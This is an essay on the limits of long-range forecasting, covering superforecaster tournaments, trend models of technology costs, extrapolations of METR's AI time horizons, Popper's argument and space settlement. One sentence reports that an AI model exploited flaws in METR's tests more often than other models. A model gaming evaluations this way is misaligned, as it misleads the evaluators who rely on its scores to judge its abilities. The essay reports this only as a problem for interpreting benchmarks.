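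The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These data don't justify accepting superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk on the grounds that they are the best forecasters we have, or domain experts' higher estimates on the grounds that they were less wrong about AI's progress. The two groups' overall accuracy was too similar to favour either. A forecast of AI's test scores in 2025 also leaves out much of what divides people about 2100, such as whether very capable AI would be hard to control and whether governments would act in time.

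With 38 questions over three years, a modest relationship between short-run accuracy and long-run judgment could be hard to detect, so the lack of a correlation doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. For now, though, short-run scores can't be used as a shortcut for assessing long-run judgment.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can check their answers for a long time. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

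That pattern is suggestive, but careful reasoning could also produce it. Someone who believes in a danger from AI much more capable than today's should give it a low probability in the next few years and a much higher one by 2100. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether forecasters reasoned this way or just didn't expect to be embarrassed if they were wrong.

### Newer scores for AI forecasts

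In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of several hundred AI experts about once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single expert's range can therefore leave out much of the uncertainty in the field.

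In a survey that closed in December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

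The miss was real but less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not always the same one, and between them they had solved three. With so few problems, solving two or three more can raise a score a lot. On some points, the superforecasters also disagreed among themselves more than the experts disagreed with them, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

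The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a separate survey, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on AI benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how prominent AI would become in public opinion. Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, and they can be right about what the systems can do but wrong about how the public will respond.

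Forecasters have clearly improved at short distances. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, a difference of about eight months. AI systems have since caught up with the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs over one season and found that the professionals did better, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

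Both the AI systems and the people earned these scores on questions that resolved within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that researchers still need to learn how the AI systems' success declines on less conventional questions. A good record over a few months doesn't show that either AI systems or people can forecast 2060.

### What carries over to 50 or 100 years

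Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the forecasters' scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On this curve, the nuclear experts would still do better after 100 years than someone who answered 50% to everything, while forecasters of border changes would fall to that level just after 50 years.

We shouldn't rely much on this. The curve depends on only three distances, and always answering 50% is an easy rule to beat when most of the events don't happen. Answering 0% to every nuclear question scored 0.12 at 25 years, far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster moves towards the base rate as her knowledge runs out, so her expected score never rises above 0.25. A curve that rises above 0.25 would mean that forecasters stay confident when they no longer know anything useful.

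The 1997 group's forecasts about nuclear war show how much a long-range score can depend on one event. Experts on proliferation put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% over the next ten years and 11% over the next 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

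The two groups gave nearly the same answers for the whole century, 40% and 42%, so trusting the experts more because of their record so far makes almost no difference to the estimate for 2097.

A figure of 40% can be consistent with 11% over 25 years, because risk accumulates over time. If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Four periods of 25 years at 11% each give 1 − 0.89⁴, or about 37%. Similarly, a 1% risk each year comes to about 63% over a century. In the 25-year study, most people who began with a five-year estimate of 10% or more raised it by less than the formula implies. The formula's assumption of constant risk may be wrong, but a forecaster who gives a lower estimate than it implies should be able to say why she expects the risk to fall.

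How well these findings carry over depends on the claim. A self-sustaining settlement off Earth resembles the nuclear questions in that engineers can list many of the things it would need. Whether anyone will keep paying for it is more like the border questions, where expertise didn't help. For AI that can do most human work, people disagree about which steps remain, and the scored forecasts cover only a few years. Neither such a settlement nor such AI has existed before, whereas several countries already had nuclear weapons when Tetlock asked his first questions.

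Better evidence is coming slowly. More of the tournament's questions fall due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has collected forecasts of 30 measures of human progress for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Because people forecast the same measures at every distance, the results should show the decline in accuracy more directly than existing studies do. But Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy only on the one-year and three-year forecasts, so people may have put less effort into the rest.

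Scored forecasts have erred in both directions, so they don't support a general rule of lowering a forecast's probability or moving its date back. Over 25 years, people overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by 3. In the tournament, forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green hydrogen. Unless we have a specific reason to expect an error in one direction, it is safer to allow for more outcomes on both sides of the forecast.

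The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm, so they don't necessarily cancel out for someone acting on the forecasts. A government that planned around the experts' 2022 forecasts would have budgeted for green hydrogen at less than half its actual price and treated an AI winning a gold medal within three years as a remote possibility.

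## Setting the width of a trend forecast

For a technology with a long record of costs or performance, we can use past errors to decide how far a forecast's range should extend on both sides. We extend the trend from many earlier dates, measure how far off it was at each number of years ahead, and make the range for a new forecast about as wide as those errors. The trend is a reasonable starting point, because individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not beat it.

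### A random walk with drift

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared solar modules, whose inflation-adjusted price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, with coal, which cost about the same as in 1890. They imagined a sceptic asking how anyone knows that a trend will continue, since coal might become much cheaper over the next 20 years and the price of solar might go back up.

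To answer the sceptic, they gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 were chemicals and metals, and the others included transistors, solar modules, cars, beer and milk. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk and 57% for DNA sequencing.

The model uses the logarithm of the cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. If *y*ₜ is the log of the cost in year *t*, then

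*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. This model is called a random walk with drift. If a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, the random walk's forecast for next year starts from the higher price, so the shock stays in the series. The more common method fits a straight line through the data and treats the shock as a temporary departure from it. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

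To forecast τ years ahead, we start from today's log cost and add τ times the average change over the last *m* years. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons:

1. New shocks will arrive. Each adds *K*² to the variance of the error, so τ years of them add *K*²τ.
2. Our estimate of the drift is an average of only *m* noisy changes, so it has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². This adds *K*²τ²/*m*.

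The variance of the error is therefore *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*). With 30 years of data, future shocks account for most of the variance in forecasts up to 30 years ahead. Beyond that, most of it comes from not knowing the true rate of progress. With five years of data, this shift happens at five years ahead.

We also have to estimate *K* from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor is about 1.07 when *m* is 30 and 2 when *m* is 5.

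### How the formula did on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means pretending to be at an earlier date and forecasting years whose outcomes are already known. From each possible date, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large. The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, whereas in the data unusually fast or slow progress tended to carry on into the next year. Shocks in the same direction add up instead of cancelling out. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. The variance then becomes

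*K*² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*)] / (1 + θ²)

If θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every distance, but Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit those errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25. Most of the series were too short to give reliable estimates, so we can be more confident that a correction is needed than about how large it should be.

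The 6,391 forecasts also provide less evidence than that many independent forecasts would, because they overlap heavily and come from just 53 series. More seriously, Farmer and Lafond chose those series by dropping technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole record, which included the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Nuclear power was one of the 13 they dropped, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. The method is therefore safer for a technology with a long record of improvement than for one that merely looks promising.

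### A worked range at 5 and 20 years

Suppose something costs $100 today, and we have 30 years of data on its cost. Its log cost has a drift of −0.10 a year, which is a fall of about 9.5% a year, and yearly noise of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond estimated the same drift and noise for solar modules. The 95% ranges below extend two standard deviations either side of the median. Every row that depends on θ uses a value of 0.63, except the third.

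| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $61 | $14 |
| Middle half of outcomes | $44 to $84 | $6 to $30 |
| 95% range if shocks are independent | $29 to $125 | $2.40 to $76 |
| 95% range with θ = 0.63 | $23 to $157 | $1.30 to $142 |
| Chance that it costs at least $100 | 15% | 4% |

After five years, the cost will probably have fallen by about a third, but there is about a one in seven chance that it will not have fallen at all. A business that would go bankrupt unless the cost dropped to $61 would have an even chance of surviving.

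The top of the 20-year range is about 110 times the bottom, so the range is of little use to anyone who needs to know the price. But it is a better guide than the five-year range to whether the cost will fall, because the expected fall grows faster than the noise over this period. We could be confident that the product will be cheaper in 20 years and still have very little idea how much cheaper.

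The width of a 20-year forecast depends heavily on the amount of data. If the same drift and noise had been estimated from only five yearly changes, the range would run from about 27 cents to nearly $690, before allowing for the greater uncertainty about *K*.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules used 33 yearly changes in cost. It gave roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, when they cost $0.82 per watt.

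A 95% range should miss the actual outcome about one time in 20 if future errors resemble past ones. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Trend models against energy experts

Experts might forecast costs better than a formula does, because they know things that a cost series leaves out, such as which factories are under construction or which designs are close to a physical limit. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies, they took probabilistic forecasts that experts had made in various past years, generated model forecasts from past years too, and checked both against 2019 costs.

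Some of the models used a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Overall, the models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

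Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) noted in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with ranges so narrow that the true value falls outside them too often. An expert who wants to improve on a trend model could start with the model's range and narrow it only where she can name information that justifies it.

But every method in the comparison, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because policies, social pressures and markets had changed across the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are not six independent tests, because one change could have pushed all their costs down together. A range based on ordinary yearly noise in a single technology can easily miss a change like that.

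We also can't treat agreement between the two kinds of model as independent confirmation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared errors from Moore's and Wright's laws across many technologies and found that they usually had the same sign and a similar size, so when one model overestimates progress, the other usually does too.

Experts' long-range forecasts can become outdated within a few years, as happened with wind power. In 2015, a survey asked experts to predict costs decades ahead, but over the next five years costs fell far more than they had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs to fall a further 37–49% by 2050, which would leave costs 50% below the 2015 prediction.

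In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) applied the trend approach to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water). They noted that most energy-economy models had overestimated the costs of renewables and underestimated how fast people would install them. Their own forecasts depend on how much of each technology the world builds, so they are partly forecasts of what a policy would achieve. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use them, even without counting the damage from climate change.

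Forecasts of clean energy costs have erred in both directions, so it would be a mistake to lower all of them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost far more in 2024 than the tournament's forecasters had expected two years earlier, whereas the errors on wind were in the opposite direction. An electrolyser is only part of the cost of hydrogen, so this doesn't refute the forecasts by Way and colleagues. If past errors within a sector have mostly been in one direction, we can widen the range in that direction, but we should move the median as well only if we have reason to think the cause of those errors still operates.

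### How a small change in growth rate affects a fast trend

An error in the growth rate matters much more when growth is fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI may finish them in much less than two hours.

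"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and added longer ones. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on the new one. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days.

In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The table starts each trend at 16 hours and extends it for three years (1,095 days), so a doubling time of *d* days gives a horizon of 16 × 2^(1095/*d*) hours. A working year is 2,000 hours.

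| Doubling time | Horizon after three years | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024, new tasks) | about 80,000 hours | 40 years |
| 109 days (since 2024, old tasks) | about 17,000 hours | 8½ years |
| 196 days (since 2019) | about 770 hours | under 5 months |

The first answer is more than 100 times the last. Forty years of work for one person is more like a large team's project, while under five months is an ordinary assignment for an engineer. The choice between two sets of tasks alone changes the answer nearly fivefold, although both doubling times describe roughly the same models over the same period.

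An error in the starting value changes every answer in the table proportionally. If the true horizon was 32 hours rather than 16, every answer doubles. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound at the edge of what the tests could measure, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above it were unreliable. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, researchers have little evidence about where it would start to fail. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

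An interval that wide is very imprecise for a measurement, but on a fast trend it corresponds to a modest error in time. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would grow from 5 to 66 hours in about 11 months. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent values, some of which had to be cut by 20%. At the same rate, a 20% cut is equivalent to about a month of progress.

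Newer estimates are higher. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cited an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most capable models. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred that figure from Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities rather than measuring it directly. Starting from 35 hours would roughly double each answer in the table and leave the hundredfold gap between them unchanged.

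On the day Naam's post appeared, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

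We can't simply take the width of the range from Farmer and Lafond's technologies. Even the slower METR trend has a drift of about 1.3 a year in logs, while DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they kept, had a drift of 0.84. They also found that technologies that improved faster had noisier trends. If that relationship held for METR's measure, which is doubtful, the slower trend would have yearly noise of about 1.0, nearly seven times that of solar modules. A typical one-year shock could then leave the horizon at almost three times its expected value, or a little over a third of it.

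A single line from 16 hours to 80,000 hours therefore implies far more precision than the data support. A better forecast gives several growth rates, with the period and tasks behind each, so that planners can check whether a plan would work under all of them. A reader who finds the highest forecast absurd should still explain why growth will slow within three years, and by how much.

### Trends that end or change speed

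A trend can end because costs stop falling or growth reaches a limit. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several abrupt changes of trend, so their forecast errors already partly reflect such changes. But a range based on those errors only covers changes about as large and frequent as those in the data. They also suspected that production would depart from its exponential trend more often than cost does. No energy source, for example, can supply more than 100% of the world's energy.

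METR explained why replacing an exponential with an S-shaped curve that levels off doesn't work for its time horizons. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so when there is no sign of slowing, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. There may still be a ceiling, but we would need other evidence to estimate it, such as how much computing power companies can buy or how much useful training data remains.

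Trends can also speed up. METR investigated this at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with considerable uncertainty.

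How far to extend the faster trend depends on what caused it. If AI is speeding up its own development, better models could keep the rate high or raise it further. If the acceleration came mainly from spending, it should fade when spending stops growing so fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but Naam cited an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to account for much of it. He also thought part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

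Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. A forecaster should include both growth rates in the range until there is better evidence.

### Measures that stop tracking what matters

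A forecast can predict a measure correctly but still mislead about the outcome it stands for. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with television sets, whose quality improved so much that the cost of a set is a poor measure of progress. Similarly, solar modules are only part of the cost of solar power. Installation costs have fallen more slowly, and storage becomes more important as solar's share of the electricity supply grows.

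METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can mark, and most jobs are messier. AI did much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of marking it automatically. Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setup, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

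The success rate used to define the horizon is a separate choice. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% is a low bar when the main problem with these systems is reliability. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, according to Naam. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so a stricter standard mainly delays the date at which AI reaches a given task length. The gap between 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% is two doublings, which take between six months and a little over a year at the rates above.

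Naam's main criticism is more serious, because it concerns the growth rate as well as the level. He found, using data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies, that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one.

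Some of that gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would need, and Naam estimates that someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this still leaves at least a threefold difference. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but if the difference persists, a range around METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do real research.

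The November update also reports that models do poorly on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of AI that can do most human work has to allow for slower progress on tasks like these, and even the widest plausible range for software tasks does not allow for it.

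### Technologies with no data series

Farmer and Lafond could only study technologies that people were already making and pricing, so their method gives no probability that something will be built for the first time. Nobody has built a self-sustaining settlement off Earth, so there is no series of costs or sizes to extend. We could forecast a range for the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit, and a steep fall would remove one obstacle. But we still wouldn't know whether people can raise healthy children in low gravity, or whether anyone will pay for the settlement until it can survive without supplies from Earth.

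## Deciding which claims fast technological change puts in doubt

Trend forecasts need a record of costs or performance, which doesn't exist for something nobody has built. In those cases, people often argue that technology changes too fast for us to know much about distant outcomes. This is a good reason to distrust claims that depend heavily on discoveries nobody has made yet, but a poor reason to distrust claims that depend on them much less.

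### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper (not the RAND analyst of the same surname) gave the best-known version of the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his 1957 book against theories that claim to find laws of history. In outline:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
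3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. His argument depends mostly on its second step, which he thought was almost obvious: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If a chemist in 1900 had been able to predict exactly how antibiotics would work, she would have discovered them then.

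The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which claim knowledge that nobody can have yet. Deutsch thinks prophecies tend to be too gloomy, because we can often foresee a problem but not the discovery that will solve it. He would therefore rather improve our general ability to solve problems than plan around a particular future.

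In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani used Popper's argument to criticize longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. He mainly attacked the comparison between AI and climate change. He argued that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which do not last. He gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of intellectual work, though definitions vary widely.

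Masrani is right that people often extrapolate trends carelessly. The famines that *The Population Bomb* forecast for the 1970s did not happen, and critics blamed its assumption that population would keep growing exponentially without any technical or social progress. He also imagines a parent who sees a child grow one foot in the first year and two in the second, and expects the child to be fifty feet tall at fifty. But we reject that forecast because we have better information about the long run. We know roughly how tall adults are, so we can confidently forecast the child's height decades ahead.

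### What people can foresee without foreseeing inventions

Popper allowed that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He claimed to refute historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome.

Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this in the reply that Masrani was answering. The effects of climate change in 2100 depend on future batteries, solar cells and carbon capture, which nobody can predict in Popper's sense, yet few people conclude that climate policy is pointless. A climate scientist can still say how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause, and someone who studies AI can similarly say what computing power would cost in 2040 if its price kept falling at the present rate.

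Physicists understand the greenhouse effect far better than anyone understands how computing power turns into useful abilities. The forecast about AI is therefore much less reliable than the one about climate and should have a much wider range, though it isn't meaningless.

Popper's second step also fails to distinguish predicting that we will know something from predicting what we will know. Someone who finishes nearly every newspaper crossword can say that she will probably finish tomorrow's, although she doesn't know any of the answers yet. Engineers and investors make the same kind of forecast when they expect a team to solve a problem. The crossword solver can rely on hundreds of earlier puzzles, and nobody has a record like that for AGI. But this shortage of evidence is a matter of degree, and it doesn't make forecasting AGI logically impossible.

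Physical limits allow stronger forecasts. Mars never comes closer than about 55 million kilometres, so a radio message from Earth will take at least three minutes to arrive, whatever engineers invent. The forecast would fail only if relativity were wrong and signals could travel faster than light.

A limit can also show how much room there is for improvement. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about 33 megajoules, or 9 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around a dollar as household electricity. Launching a kilogram costs thousands of times more. Physics therefore doesn't rule out a very large fall in launch costs, although it gives no reason to expect one by any particular year.

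### Sorting claims by what they depend on

| Kind of claim | Example | How exposed it is to unforeseen discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | No message will reach Mars in under three minutes | Hardly at all |
| Broad outcome | AI will eventually do most human work | Moderately, if there are several routes to it |
| Date | AI will do most human work by 2040 | Heavily, because surprises can speed it up or delay it |
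| Detailed scenario | One company gets there in 2031 and its government takes it over | Very heavily |
| Denial with no time limit | AI will never do most human work | Heavily, because any new route could refute it |

Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely, because every detail has to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 35% chance.

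Having several routes to the same outcome has the opposite effect. With four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Someone who denies the outcome is claiming that all four will fail. Saying that it will never happen is a stronger claim than it sounds, because it also rules out any route that a future discovery might open.

Routes are rarely independent, though. People could in principle settle the Moon, Mars or a rotating habitat, but all three need reliable life support, healthy children and decades of funding. If any of these proves impossible, all three routes fail. We should therefore look for shared obstacles before counting routes.

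A claim that something will not happen is safer when it has a near deadline. "Nobody will live in a self-sustaining settlement off Earth by 2035" is a safe claim because many things would have to go right very quickly for it to be false. Fast technological change casts doubt both on claims that something will happen and on claims that it will not, but this does not mean we should give each a probability of 50%.

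### Confident denials and confident promises

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", a remark often quoted to show that experts are too sceptical. According to the fuller report in *The Times*, he had been describing experiments that bombarded atoms with protons, which he called a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. He was right about that method but wrong to extend the conclusion to every other method. That autumn, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons.

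A less famous example from 1940 has the same structure. *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article by J. Harrington that reassured readers that uranium experiments would not blow up New York. French physicists had started a chain reaction, but the neutrons were too fast to split many more atoms, and the reaction died out. The experimenters warned that the reaction might die out only under their own conditions, but according to Harrington, most scientists thought it very likely that this was true in general. By the end of 1942, a team in Chicago had produced a self-sustaining reaction, using graphite to slow the neutrons.

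In *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, the futurist Anders Sandberg argued that failing to produce something under known conditions supports the claim that it can't happen at all only if nobody can change those conditions or the result extrapolates smoothly beyond them. The impossibility also has to matter to the question. For instance, it may be impossible to stop language models from making things up, but that doesn't show they can't be dangerous, because people make things up too and can still be dangerous.

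Sandberg's test is useful for interpreting current evidence about AI. METR's finding that models could not design useful tests of AI is evidence about models in late 2026. To conclude that AI will never do such work, we would also need a reason to think that different training or designs won't fix the problem.

The quotations about flight need checking too. Lord Kelvin probably never said the words attributed to him, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. He did write in an 1896 letter that he had no faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning, which expresses strong doubt but doesn't rule it out. The astronomer Simon Newcomb went further in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901, claiming that a machine able to carry one man at will would require a new metal or a new force. In October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that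 a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

Wilbur Wright's mistake is more instructive, because he knew the subject as well as anyone alive. He admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years after that prediction. Wright was wrong about the date, but he had no general prejudice against flying machines.

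These stories show how an informed person can be wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. People repeat the mistaken denials because they are funny, while hardly anyone collects the many correct dismissals of perpetual-motion machines.

Optimistic forecasts have been just as wrong, sometimes about the same technology. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected his listeners' children to have electricity "too cheap to meter". A year later the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades, but there are still no fusion power stations.

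*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had reached verdicts on five prominent AI predictions by September. Only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete, AI would write 90% of code, AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

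Some of those misses may also be mainly about timing, and being wrong by a year is very different from being wrong about whether something can happen. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's Claude Code as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. He has an interest in saying so, and one AI company is not the whole software industry.

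Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI's promoters sustain attention and investment by promising a future so vague and distant that nobody can check the promises now. This is a good reason to ask promoters for definitions and dates, and to consider who gains when people believe them. It doesn't show that the promises are false, and a denial with no date is equally hard to check.

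### A self-sustaining settlement off Earth

In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published "The Colonization of Space" in *Physics Today*. He proposed large cylindrical habitats, built mainly from lunar material, that would use sunlight for power and rotate to simulate gravity. His table of possible stages gave 1988 as the earliest date for a habitat of 10,000 people, and 2008 for one that might hold millions.

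No such habitats exist. O'Neill was estimating how soon people could build them if they started promptly, and nobody started, so history didn't test his engineering. That does little to excuse anyone who used his dates to plan, because construction also depended on whether governments would pay, and nobody could work that out from his calculations.

When he wrote, NASA expected the Space Shuttle to make access to orbit cheap and routine. Its planners hoped for dozens of flights a year, but the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that the Shuttle had cost about $54,500 for each kilogram it took to low orbit. The advertised price for SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 was about $2,700 per kilogram, roughly a twentieth as much.

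Crewed flight did not advance in the same way. People have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, but only a few at a time, and they depend on supplies from Earth. The last Apollo astronauts left the Moon in 1972. If high launch prices had been the only obstacle to a settlement, their fall should have brought one much closer than it did.

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, examined the other obstacles in *A City on Mars* (2023). They had planned an optimistic guide to space settlement but became sceptical during their research. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy pregnancies and children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. No one has spent more than about three days in partial gravity, and that was on the Moon. Martian soil contains toxic perchlorates, and the surface gets far more radiation than Earth's.

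A settlement would also have to recycle its air, water and food almost completely. The best-known attempt, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, sealed eight people in for two years in the early 1990s, and its managers had to pump in oxygen when the level fell dangerously low. The Weinersmiths doubt that a settlement could support itself financially, and worry that competition for the best sites could cause conflict because space law is unclear about who may use what.

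These objections are strong reasons to doubt the dates that enthusiasts give, and the Weinersmiths mostly argue for doing the research first and settling later, on a large scale. But the objections don't show that a settlement is impossible. The claim that it is impossible would have to hold through centuries of future biology and engineering, and no known physical law rules out living beyond Earth.

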